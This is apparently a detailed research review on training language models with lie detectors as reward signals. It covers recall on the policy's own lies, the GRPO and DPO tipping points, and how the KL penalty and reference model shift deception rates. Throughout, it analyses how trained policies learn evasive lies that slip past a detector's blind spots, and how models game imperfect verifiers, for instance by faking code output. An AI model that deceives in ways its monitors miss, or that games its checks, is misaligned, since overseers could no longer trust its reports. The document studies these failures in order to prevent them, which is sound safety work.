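Headline recall is measured on lies written before training, so it must be distinguished from recall on the policy's own lies, which is the share of the trained policy's lies that the detector flags. The two are equal if the policy's lies resemble a representative sample of the test lies. Training can make the two differ because undetected lies receive more reward than detected ones.

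### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of the test lies are flat denials and 10% are evasions. The detector catches 97% of the denials but only 20% of the evasions. Its headline recall is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.893

or about 89%. The rewards from the two FAR.AI studies then give these results:

| Lies the policy tells | Recall on those lies | Average reward (truth earns 1) | How often such a lie beats the truth |
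|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as the test set | 89% | −0.68 | 18% |
| Denials only | 97% | −0.91 | 14% |
| Evasions only | 20% | 1.40 | 61% |

A policy that told only evasions would gain on average from lying, because four in five of its lies would go undetected. A developer who knew only the headline recall would wrongly conclude that the policy would lose by lying.

GRPO could reach that point without lying in general ever earning more reward than telling the truth. Suppose a reward model scores each kind of answer at its average reward, and a group of eight answers contains six truths, one denial and one evasion. The group's average is 0.81. The denial scores far below that and the truths and the evasion score above it, so the update makes denials rarer and truths and evasions more common. Once the denials have gone, a group of seven truths and one evasion averages 1.05. The truths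 are now slightly below average, so evasions start to replace them. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a policy like this could become more honest early in training and less honest later.

### The condition for every kind of lie

The example generalises. Divide lies into kinds that the reward model can tell apart, and let r_k be the share of kind k that the detector catches. Headline recall is an average of these shares, weighted by how common each kind is in the test set. The policy chooses its own weights. For honesty to earn the most reward, the break-even condition has to hold separately for each kind:

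r_k > (U − T) / (U − D), for every kind of lie the policy can learn

With the studies' rewards, the detector must catch more than a third of even the kind it handles worst.

Headline recall does put a limit on how common a profitable kind of lie can be in the test set. If a kind makes up a share w of the test lies and the detector catches at most a third of it, headline recall can be no higher than 1 − 2w/3. Turning this round gives the largest possible w:

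| Headline recall | Largest share of test lies that a profitable kind could make up |
|---|---|
| 57% | 65% |
| 70% | 45% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 95% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 1.5% |

This may be part of the reason why raising recall kept making policies more honest well past the calculated break-even point. Higher recall leaves fewer examples of any kind of lie that earns reward in the reward model's training data. But the limit applies only to lies in the test set. A policy that writes its own answers may produce a kind of lie that the test set doesn't contain, and that kind has no effect on headline recall.

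The condition also depends on how finely the learner can distinguish between lies. If it can't tell them apart at all, there is only one kind and the break-even recall is a third, as before. If it could tell every lie from every other, each would be its own kind, with a recall of either 0 or 1, and only a perfect detector would meet the condition. A real reward model is somewhere between these extremes, and so is the observed tipping point of 60–75%. But the condition can't predict that figure, because nobody knows in advance which kinds of lie the reward model will learn to recognise or whether the policy will discover them.

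Raising the penalty is a poor way to make up for low recall on one kind of lie. With rewards of 2 for a missed lie and 1 for the truth, a kind of lie no longer earns more than the truth on average once the reward for a caught lie falls to 2 − 1/r_k, where r_k is the detector's recall on that kind. For the evasions in the example, that reward is −3, which seems manageable, but it is −18 for a kind the detector catches 5% of the time and −98 for one it catches 1% of the time. If the detector never catches a kind of lie, no penalty makes any difference. In standard preference learning, no penalty is enough even for the evasions. If caught lies lost every comparison with the truth, the 80% of evasions that the detector misses would still win 73% of theirs, so evasions would win 58% overall.

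### The scores of trained policies

The deceptive policies in the 2025 experiment behaved as if they had found such a weak spot. The detector missed nearly all the lies told by the policy that Cundy and Gleave trained at 57% recall. If it missed every one, the policy's average reward under the assigned values was 1.93, nearly twice what an honest policy would earn. The headline recall implies an average reward of only 0.34.

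The rewards also explain why many of these lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lie that scores just below the threshold earns the same reward of 2 as one that scores close to zero, so the policy gains nothing by lowering the score further. The threshold was also above 0.999, so a lie could score very high and still pass.

A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but the number of false alarms it causes depends on the policy. The DPO policy's mostly truthful answers also had raised scores, so the same change would have flagged many honest answers. This applies only when the lower threshold is used to check a policy that never trained against it. Using it for labelling would be a different experiment, with higher headline recall, and the next policy would have to score below the new threshold to avoid detection.

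Some lies score lower than truthful answers, so any threshold low enough to flag them would flag those truthful answers too. Hollinsworth and colleagues give three answers to the same question from different training runs of a 70-billion-parameter model. The undetected lie scored 0.0009 and the truthful answer 0.0043. One example can't show how often this happens. Differences in wording probably contribute, since the probe responds to an answer's wording as well as its truth.

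### Kinds of lie that detectors miss without any training

Tests of detectors on models that never trained against them suggest that recall is usually uneven to begin with, so a policy could exploit that unevenness.

The largest of these comparisons is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers tested detectors on models they had instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. An existing type of probe scored a median of 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, scored 0.81 on instructed lies and 0.65 on trained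 ones.

The older probe could still partly distinguish trained lies from honest answers. It scored the lie higher about 75% of the time, down from 91% for instructed lies. But its threshold was in the wrong place for these lies, much as it was for the lies of Cundy and Gleave's policy.

To find out what caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to hide the same belief about gender. The older probe did little better than guessing on these lies too, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The new probe scored 0.85 on them, which suggests that the training caused its failure on the trained models. Some lies may be mislabelled, since it is hard to establish what a model believes, but mislabelling alone is unlikely to explain why the two probes failed on different models.

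Results for AI agents also depend on the kind of deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for outright falsification caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the same setting. Lowering the allowed false-alarm rate to 1% cut the falsification probe's recall to 18.9%, even though it ranked deceptive runs above other runs almost perfectly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that one existing probe's scores range from 0.39 to 0.94 across test settings.

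Deeper access to a model doesn't reliably solve this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on some types of lie and tested them on others, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to more of a model's layers did not always improve detection of the unfamiliar types, although larger probes continued to help. The examples came from Liars' Bench, a collection of different types of lie. *Liars' Bench* had already found that existing detectors consistently fail on some types, especially when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

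### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues study how this unevenness affects training with imperfect verifiers. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and systematic if it depends on the question or on some feature of the answer. Random error rates stay constant throughout training, but systematic ones can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

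To compare the two, the researchers trained models to add and subtract long decimals, a task in which they could check every answer exactly. Both models began by getting about 20% of the problems right. The researchers then made the verifier accept certain wrong answers, which corresponds to a lie detector's misses. After training, they tested the models on 500 new problems:

| Wrong answers the verifier accepted | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
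|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half, chosen at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Any within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any containing the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered performance by only a few points, while every systematic pattern lowered it far more. The size of the drop depended on what else the model did when it used the trigger. "Certainly" is easy to put in front of proper working, so the model still solved many of the problems. With "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code and then make up the output.

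The near-miss pattern shows most clearly why an error rate measured before training can mislead. Within about 50 steps, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. For a lie detector, recall on the policy's own lies would have dropped to almost nothing while headline recall stayed the same. The researchers also tried a verifier that accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and lowered its initial error rate, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo.

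Triggers did less damage when they worked less reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger at all. This supports requiring the condition to hold for every kind of lie, since the damage depended on how often each kind of wrong answer was accepted. The exact percentages don't carry over to lie detectors, which have to meet a stricter condition than verifiers.

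These patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers planted the weak spots themselves, and a single word is a much simpler trigger than a probe's weak spots are likely to have. Evidence from verifiers with naturally occurring flaws is mixed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, policies trained against an AI judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because they learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. In another, unit tests accepted some wrong programs, but the problem didn't grow over 800 training steps.

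Gupta and Joshi also point out that researchers measure nearly all verifier error rates on fixed sets of answers. One verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Because that test involved no reinforcement learning, they treat it as a hypothesis that the same thing happens during training to verifiers that do have an answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where language-model verifiers did better than rule-based ones on a fixed test but policies exploited them more during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. The equivalent for a lie detector is to report recall on the policy's own lies.

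Systematic errors in the other direction did much less harm, because models learned to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Something similar may happen under SOLiD-Defer, where a truthful answer loses its reward if the detector wrongly flags it. If false alarms follow a pattern, the policy can learn to phrase truthful answers in ways that avoid them. Cundy and Gleave make this point about a detector that catches every lie but raises many false alarms. The same effect may help explain why Hollinsworth and colleagues found no increase in deception even when false alarms were very common.

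Egashira and colleagues also switched to a perfect verifier for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten repaired most of the damage from milder triggers, but preventing the "python" collapse required it for every other step. In most cases, the model kept using the trigger alongside correct working.

The nearest equivalent in SOLiD would be to have experts review a random sample of the answers that the detector doesn't flag. Unlike the detector, random reviews catch every kind of lie equally often. In the example of denials and evasions, experts would have to review just over a sixth of the unflagged answers to raise recall on evasions from 20% to a third. For a dataset of 120,000 answers in which a tenth are lies, that is about 18,000 extra reviews. Reaching a third on a kind of lie that the detector never caught would take twice as many.

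### Whether more compute removes the damage

Much of the optimism about training with imperfect verifiers comes from work on random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive corrections for a verifier that flips its verdicts at fixed rates. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and found that flipping up to 20% of the results lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty was larger than that difference. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that this doesn't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. When they replaced the unit tests with a small AI verifier, the model's best score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 for training without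 errors. That was a single run, and the small verifier may simply have made more mistakes.

The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that random errors only slow learning when there is no KL penalty. If so, enough extra computation should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on school-level maths problems in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, flipped correct and incorrect verdicts at rates from 0 to 50%, and increased computation by having the model write 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem.

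More answers per problem improved accuracy at every level of noise but didn't close the gap with a perfect verifier. In the curve fitted for the larger model, each doubling of the number of answers adds about 3.4 percentage points. Flipping 40% of verdicts in both directions lowers accuracy by about 18 points, so making that up would take roughly five doublings, if the curve held that far. But with 30% of verdicts flipped, the larger model did better with 64 answers per problem than with a perfect verifier and only four.

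These results don't clearly contradict the theory. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a small KL penalty, and the theory predicts a lasting gap with such a penalty. They also ran each setting only once, for a single pass through the data. They conclude that rejecting right answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found. But the curves Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted don't support their conclusion. The two errors have almost the same effect in the larger model, and accepting wrong answers does more harm in the smaller one.

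Even this partial remedy works only if the errors are random. When a verifier makes a new random error on each answer, generating more answers lets the errors partly cancel out. A lie detector with a blind spot makes the same mistake every time, so more answers only give the policy more chances to find the blind spot. More preference data could make the problem worse. The labellers' choices in SOLiD are partly random, since a missed lie loses 27% of its comparisons with the truth. Extra data would average out that randomness but leave the detector's verdicts unchanged, so the reward model would learn more accurately which lies the detector misses.

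## Whether training can find the detector's gaps

In SOLiD, a policy can exploit the detector's blind spots only if the reward model has learned where they are. High recall can therefore produce honesty in a second way. At 95% recall, a missed lie still earns more than the truth, but the labels may contain too few missed lies for the reward model to learn what distinguishes them. Cundy and Gleave think some of their policies were honest at about 90% recall because the reward model did not learn to recognize the limited number of missed lies.

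### How rarely the labels show that lying can pay

The reward models in the 2025 study learned from about 58,500 pairs, each containing one lie and one truthful answer. At recall r, the detector misses a share 1 − r of the lies, and only those missed lies show that lying can be rewarded. That leaves about 17,500 such examples at 70% recall, 5,850 at 90% and 585 at 99%.

These examples are also noisy. The default reward model never learns whether the detector caught a lie, only which answer the labeller chose. Labellers reject a missed lie 27% of the time and choose a caught one 12% of the time. At high recall there are so many caught lies that their occasional wins outnumber those of the missed lies. The assigned preferences imply roughly these numbers:

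| Recall | Missed lies | Missed lies that win | Caught lies that win | Share of winning lies that were missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23,400 | 17,100 | 4,200 | 80% |
| 70% | 17,550 | 12,800 | 4,900 | 72% |
| 80% | 11,700 | 8,600 | 5,600 | 61% |
| 90% | 5,850 | 4,300 | 6,300 | 41% |
| 95% | 2,925 | 2,100 | 6,600 | 24% |
| 99% | 585 | 430 | 6,900 | 6% |

Above about 86% recall, most winning lies are lies that the detector caught but that won by chance. A reward model that learns what winning lies have in common would therefore learn mainly about missed lies at 70% recall, but about noise at 95%.

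A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, since 5,850 is a lot for this experiment. Cundy and Gleave needed only 300 labelled examples to train a probe with 80% recall. But the probe had clean labels and an easier task. It only had to separate lies from truths, which the original model's activations already distinguish well, whereas the reward model has to separate the lies that one particular probe misses from the lies it catches.

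The reward model can probably represent the pattern, because it starts as a copy of the Llama model whose activations the probe reads, and the probe's score depends only on a weighted sum of those activations. In principle, it could reproduce the detector's classifications almost exactly. But there is too little clean evidence to distinguish the detector's rule from others that fit the labels nearly as well.

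### What the reward model recognised

Cundy and Gleave measured how much their categorical reward model, which trains on the assigned rewards, had learned about the detector. For each answer, the model estimates the probability of each of four rewards (2, 1, −1 and −5) and outputs the expected value. The −5 reward is for a few hundred broken answers, such as random text, that the researchers added to the training data. They counted an answer as recognised if the model's output was within 0.5 of the correct reward.

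The model recognised nearly all truthful answers, whatever the detector's recall. Its record on missed lies was much more uneven:

| Detector's recall | Missed lies that the reward model recognised |
|---|---|
| About 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 88% | 35% |
| Close to 100% | Close to 0% |

The share of caught lies that the reward model recognized rose instead, from about 80% when the detector's recall was 60% to nearly all when it was close to 100%. At the highest recalls, the reward model could still tell lies from truths but scored almost every lie as if the detector had caught it. Training a policy on those scores doesn't reward lying, even though some lies would have earned 2 under the assigned rewards.

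The researchers give two reasons for the decline. The reward model has fewer missed lies to learn from, and "caught" becomes the better guess for any lie it is unsure about. Bayes' rule shows how strong the second effect is. With rewards of 2, 1 and −1, a lie has a higher expected reward than the truth only if the chance that the detector missed it is above two thirds. Before looking at the answer, that chance is 1 − r. The answer therefore needs some feature that is more than

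2r / (1 − r)

times as common among missed lies as among caught ones. That is 3 times at 60% recall, about 5 times at 70%, 18 times at 90% and 198 times at 99%. A loose association between evasive wording and going undetected might be enough at 60% recall, but it would be far too weak at 90%.

The recognition figures probably understate how many lies the reward model would score above the truth. A missed lie counted as recognised only if it scored at least 1.5, which means the model predicted a chance of about 83% or more that the detector would miss it. But a lie outscores the truth once that chance passes 67%, so lies between those two levels counted as unrecognised even though a policy would gain by telling them. A policy also doesn't need the reward model to recognise every kind of missed lie. Recognising 35% of missed lies could be plenty if the policy can write lies of the recognised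 kinds for most questions.

There are no equivalent figures for the default reward model. Adding the same amount to all its scores would leave its predictions unchanged, so its scores are harder to compare with the assigned rewards. It learned from noisier labels, so it was probably worse at recognising missed lies.

### Giving the reward model better information

Cundy and Gleave used the categorical model as a stand-in for a more powerful reward model. They note that it would reach the same solution as the default model with unlimited data. The categorical model has an advantage when data is limited, because the assigned reward shows directly whether the detector caught a lie.

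GRPO policies trained against the categorical reward model became honest only above about 75% recall, compared with about 60% for the default model. This is the most direct evidence that the reward model's learning helps determine the tipping point, because the answers, the detector and the assigned rewards were the same in both cases. The break-even recall for a policy that lies blindly was slightly lower with the categorical model (33%) than with the default one (38%), so if average reward decided the outcome, the tipping point should have fallen slightly rather than risen.

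The size of the increase is uncertain, because 60% is the lowest of the paper's figures for the default model. If the true figure is 70% or 75%, the increase shrinks to five points or disappears. It is more certain that deception rose, because the researchers also report that the categorical model generally led to more deception at the same recall. But better recognition of missed lies may not be the only cause. If the categorical model produced larger gaps between its scores, those gaps would also have outweighed the KL penalty more easily.

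### From a modest advantage to near-total deception

Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's declining recognition of missed lies fully explains why policies are honest at high recall. When the detector's recall fell from 88% to 70%, the categorical model's recognition of missed lies rose from 35% to 55%, or to about 1.6 times its earlier level. The policies' deception rate rose much more, from about 25% to about 90%, or to nearly four times its earlier level.

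But the comparison leaves out the number of missed lies, which also rose. At 88% recall, the detector misses 12% of the lies in the dataset and the reward model recognises 35% of those, so it gives a high score to about 4% of all lies. At 70% recall, the figure is 55% of 30%, or about 17%, which is roughly four times as high. The deception rate also rose about fourfold, but the close match is probably a coincidence, since a policy need not lie in proportion to this share. Still, the increase would have made highly scored lies easier for the policy to find.

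Reinforcement learning may account for much of the rest, because it can turn a small advantage in reward into a near-total preference. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and neither FAR.AI study tested it. GRPO takes the difference between each answer's score and its group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose that seven truthful answers score 1.0 and one evasive lie scores 1.1. The lie is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and it would still be if it scored 2.0. In this idealised group, the update depends on which answer scores higher, not on how much higher. Real truthful answers vary in score, and that variation could obscure a very small advantage.

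The advantage also compounds. Suppose a policy starts with one evasive lie for every 99 truthful answers, and each update raises the odds of lying by 5%. After 100 updates, lies make up 57% of its answers, and after 200 they make up more than 99%. If each update lowered the odds by 5% instead, the lies would nearly disappear. The policies in the 2025 study trained on about 290 batches of 512 answers, with two updates per batch, so a modest advantage had time to grow very large.

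A gradual change in the reward model could therefore cause a sudden change in the policy. As recall falls, the average score of an evasive lie may rise from just below that of a truthful answer to just above it, and the policy would then move towards lying instead of away from it. This fits the extreme deception rates in the 2025 study. It fits the more gradual curve in the 2026 replication less well, but the KL penalty was usually stronger there and may have stopped those policies partway.

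### How strongly reward models favour missed lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested reward models on held-out data by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen lie that the detector missed would score higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 means that neither tends to score higher, and a value above 0.5 means that the missed lies do.

The researchers propose that higher recall weakens the reward model's preference for lies the detector misses, and that a weaker preference makes the final policy less deceptive. Both effects were in the expected direction. They calculated the correlation between the preference and the undetected deception rate separately for each model, and it ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama models and from 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen models. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in deception that is associated with the preference,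 which is about a quarter to three quarters for Llama and about half to nine tenths for Qwen.

These correlations don't establish that the preference causes the deception, because changing the detector's recall changes more than the reward model. Cundy (2025) points out in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that the detector affects the policy only through the preference data. But those data also shape the reference model, and a more deceptive reference model could also raise the final deception rate.

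The link between recall and the preference has a different weakness. To make the runs comparable, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a held-out lie as missed if it scored below 0.999, even when they had used a lower threshold for labelling. In the 2025 study, about 20% of lies scored below 0.999. If the same were true here, a labelling detector with 99% recall would have caught 19 out of 20 of those lies, so a perfect reward model would score them low and favour only the remaining 5% or so. The measured preference would therefore fall as recall rose, however well the reward model learned.

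The recognition figures from 2025 don't have this problem, because they compare each lie's score with the reward it received in labelling. So they are better evidence that when recall is high, reward models fail to learn about missed lies.

The measure is an average, so it can also hide lies that score higher than honest answers. If a fifth of missed lies outscored every honest answer and the rest scored below every honest answer, the result would be 0.2, which looks like a clear preference for honesty. But a policy could still learn to tell only the kinds of lie in that top fifth.

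Comparing models of different sizes at the same recall largely avoids the problem with the fixed threshold. Larger reward models favoured missed lies more strongly at recalls of 80% or below, but there was no significant trend at higher recalls. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, but even they had too few at 90% recall and above. Cundy and Gleave had warned that larger reward models might learn to recognise successful evasion from fewer examples. The final policies still became less deceptive as model size increased, which Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute partly to more honest reference models.

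### Why GRPO finds gaps that DPO misses

Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO policies at moderate recall to GRPO comparing several answers to the same question. Since the question doesn't change, any difference in score must come from the answers. DPO trains on only one pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the answer from that of the question.

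Suppose the detector tends to miss lies that mention public reports. A GRPO policy might write eight answers about the museum's fabricated exhibit, including two such lies. If the reward model scores those two highest, the update makes similar answers more likely. In the DPO data, the same question comes with one truthful answer and one lie that the detector catches, a flat claim that auditors have verified the exhibit. Lies that mention public reports appear only with other questions. Every pair in DolusChat contains one lie and one truth, so DPO training never directly compares a missed lie with a caught one.

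This can't fully explain the difference, because the reward model behind GRPO learns from the same pairs and has the same difficulty. If it learned nothing about which lies the detector misses, a GRPO policy would have nothing to exploit. The difference probably comes from how each method uses a weak pattern once it has found one. The reward model only has to score lies that evade the detector slightly higher. The policy then writes about 150,000 answers during training, and the updates strengthen whichever kinds score well, which can include kinds of lie that never appear in the dataset.

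DPO has to learn to write evasive lies from the same weak pattern, without trying any out. It can much more easily learn how often lies are preferred overall, because every pair provides evidence about that. This would explain why the deception rate of DPO policies rose gradually as recall fell.

The comparison was not quite even, because the reward model made four passes through the pairs and DPO made two. A longer DPO run might have learned more about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues left DPO out of their study because its limited exploration makes it a weaker test of the method. It is therefore unknown whether much larger models trained with DPO would stay honest at moderate recall.

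### What could raise the tipping point

Policies might stay honest at high recall because the reward model can't recognise the lies the detector misses, rather than because the incentive to lie has gone. In that case, more data could raise the tipping point, because it would depend on how well the reward model learns. If the tipping point depended only on the average reward for lying, it would stay close to the break-even recall even with more data.

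Suppose a reward model needs 17,550 missed lies in its data before a policy can exploit them. A dataset of 58,500 pairs contains that many at 70% recall. A dataset ten times as large would contain that many at 97% recall, and one a hundred times as large would at 99.7%. A real reward model is unlikely to need a fixed number, because a larger dataset also contains more caught lies, and "caught" is still the better prediction where the model can't distinguish them from missed ones. Neither study varied the number of pairs to test this.

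The 2026 replication offers some indirect evidence. Its policy at 70% recall was less deceptive, and shorter reward-model training is one likely reason. But Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the shorter training because the reward model seemed to have learned most of what it could by then, so it is unclear how much the extra passes would have mattered.

Labelling the policy's own answers during training could also make missed lies less scarce. Suppose a detector has 90% recall on the original dataset, so it misses 10% of the lies there, but misses 60% of the lies that a partly trained policy tells. If developers used it to label a new batch of that policy's answers and retrained the reward model on those labels, the reward model would have many more examples of lies that the detector missed. Neither study tried this.

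In SOLiD-Defer, wrongly flagged truths lose reward too, and Cundy and Gleave suspect this gives the reward model extra information about the detector. At 99% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the data contain 585 missed lies and 5,850 wrongly flagged truths. Together, these errors outnumber the missed lies in standard SOLiD at 90% recall. But the wrongly flagged truths may be of little use for evasion, because a deceptive policy needs to know which lies look like truths to the detector.

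A tipping point measured in one experiment therefore applies only to the reward model and amount of data used in it. A developer who found that 80% recall was enough in a small trial would need to test again before training a stronger reward model on a larger dataset, even with the same detector.

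## How the KL penalty and the starting model move the tipping point

The KL penalty discourages a policy from lying more often than the reference model does, even when an undetected lie scores higher than the truth. The penalty is larger for answers that the reference model rarely gives, so how much the policy lies depends partly on the penalty's strength, β, and partly on how often the reference model already lies.

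### The best policy under a KL penalty

For any set of rewards, one policy maximises the average reward minus the penalty. It gives each answer the probability

reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Each answer has a price, which is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does. At the maximum, reward minus price is the same for every answer, since otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability from one answer to another. The formula has its roots in control theory, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

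When comparing two kinds of answer, Z cancels out:

odds of A against B = odds under the reference model × exp[(reward of A − reward of B) / β]

Neither FAR.AI study uses this formula to predict how often a policy will lie, but their rewards provide most of its inputs. Suppose the reference model lies in 5% of its answers, the detector catches a share r of those lies, and the reward model has learned the assigned rewards perfectly. The 5% is a guess, because Cundy and Gleave report only that their reference model didn't lie at a substantial rate. Their default β was 0.1.

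A missed lie earns one point more than the truth, so the formula multiplies its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Under the reference model, the odds of a missed lie against the truth are 0.05(1 − r) to 0.95. Multiplying the two gives

odds of a missed lie against the truth ≈ 1,159 × (1 − r)

Caught lies earn two points less than the truth and all but disappear. At 99% recall the odds are still about 12 to 1, so the best policy lies in 92% of its answers. It becomes mostly honest only when recall is above about 99.9%. A stronger penalty changes the result completely:

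| Recall | Lies at β = 0.1 | Lies at β = 0.2 | Lies at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 99.7% | 71% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 54% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The KL penalty on lying explains the difference. At 68% recall, missed lies make up 1.6% of the reference model's answers. A policy that gave only missed lies would make them about 60 times more likely. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 4.1, and the penalty is β times this number. At β = 0.1, the policy loses 0.41 points to gain one, so lying raises its total. At β = 0.5, it would lose about two points for the same gain.

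With the default penalty and a perfect reward model, nearly all of the 2025 policies' answers at 90% recall should have been lies. The penalty therefore can't by itself explain why those policies were honest. Either the reward model must have failed to recognise most of the lies that the detector missed, or the policies failed to find them.

If the reward model instead couldn't distinguish missed lies from caught ones at all, it would give every lie the average score of 2 − 3r. At β = 0.1, the best policy would then become mostly honest at a recall of about 24%. This is a little below the break-even recall of 33% because the KL penalty favours the mostly honest reference model. The observed tipping point of 60–75% is well above 24% and well below 99.9%, as expected if the reward model had learned part of the detector's pattern.

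The formula describes the best possible policy, but training may end well before reaching it. If the reference model tells a certain kind of undetected lie once in 10,000 answers, the best policy at β = 0.1 would tell it about twice as often as the truth. But a GRPO policy in the 2025 study wrote only about 150,000 answers during training. At the reference model's rate, that lie would appear about 15 times, which might be too few for the updates to reinforce it.

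### What happened when β varied

Cundy and Gleave trained GRPO policies with a range of KL penalties at two detector settings, which had recall of about 68% and about 91%.

At 68% recall, a stronger KL penalty greatly reduced deception. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. According to FAR.AI's summary of the study, the deception rate peaked at 95% and fell to about 25% as β rose from 0 to 0.5. The formula gives 11% at the strongest penalty, but it would give 25% if the reference model lied in about 12% of its answers instead of 5%. The figure would also be higher if the reward model exaggerated the difference in reward between undetected lies and truthful answers.

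At 91% recall, β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave therefore credit the penalty with helping to keep policies honest only at the lower recall. At the higher recall, they attribute honesty to the reward model's failure to recognise lies that the detector missed. The formula supports this reading, because weakening the penalty magnifies any advantage that a lie has over the truth. If the policy had found lies that reliably scored higher, it should have shifted to them at low β. A strong penalty is therefore most useful when the detector is mediocre.

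Very weak penalties also ruined the text. At β = 0.001, every answer followed one template, which began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and then added short phrases from the context. The formula predicts something like this, because under a very weak penalty even tiny differences in score push the policy towards a single form of answer. If one lie scores 0.1 higher than another, the best policy favours it by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.001.

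A developer would probably notice templated answers and strengthen the KL penalty, but a penalty strong enough to keep the text readable may still be far too weak to prevent lying. At the default β of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, yet policies trained at 60–70% detector recall still lied more than 85% of the time.

Without a KL penalty, the training objective no longer refers to the starting model (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The starting model can still affect the result, because it determines which answers the policy tries first. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of reasoning models, finds that a policy trained without the penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. If undetected lies work the same way, the policy would settle on those its starting model was most likely to produce.

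DPO policies showed no clear response to β. Their deception rate stayed below 10% even at extremely low values of β, which Cundy and Gleave take as evidence that DPO remains fairly truthful however strong the penalty is. But they ran this test only at about 90% recall, where β made little difference to GRPO policies either. A test at 68% recall would have been more informative, since β did affect GRPO policies at that level.

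### How much the reference model lies

The formula multiplies the reference model's odds of lying, so a strong penalty protects less against lying when the reference model is dishonest. At β = 0.5 and 68% recall, the policy lies 11% of the time if the reference model lies 5% of the time, and about 60% of the time if the reference model lies 39% of the time.

The higher figure comes from the 2026 replication by Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their 8-billion-parameter reference model, fine-tuned on labels from a detector with 70% recall, lied in 39% of its answers under the 2025 judging instructions and 47% under the replication's, up from 23.5% and 30% before fine-tuning. In the 2025 study, by contrast, fine-tuning seems to have made the model more honest.

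It isn't clear why the two studies differ. The reference model learns from the answers labellers chose, some of which are lies. Under the assigned preferences, lies make up about 36% of the chosen answers at 60% recall and 13% at 99% recall. Cundy and Gleave were surprised that their reference model didn't pick up this tendency, and suggest that a single pass through such noisy data wasn't enough. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also made a single pass, with the same learning rate and batch size.

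Recall can affect the final policy through the reference model as well as the reward model, because higher recall removes lies from the fine-tuning data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a regression. It estimated how the final policy's undetected deception rate varied with the reference model's own undetected deception rate and with the reward model's preference for missed lies over honest answers, holding the other factor constant in each case. They rescaled both factors to compare their effects directly.

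The researchers ran the regression separately for 14 experimental settings, which differed in model family, training data and other details. Both factors were associated with more deception in every setting. In 12 of them, the two effects did not differ significantly in size. In the other two, the reward model's preference had a clearly larger effect, and the reference model's effect was indistinguishable from zero.

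The result supports the researchers' view that larger models ended up more honest partly because their reference models lied less. It also means developers can improve the reference model as well as the detector. For example, they could fine-tune the reference model only on answers that experts have confirmed to be truthful.

"About equal" somewhat overstates the evidence from the 12 settings, though, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, particularly in small samples. One setting had nine runs and another had five, and each regression estimated three numbers. Hollinsworth and colleagues say the results from the smaller settings shouldn't count as positive evidence of equality.

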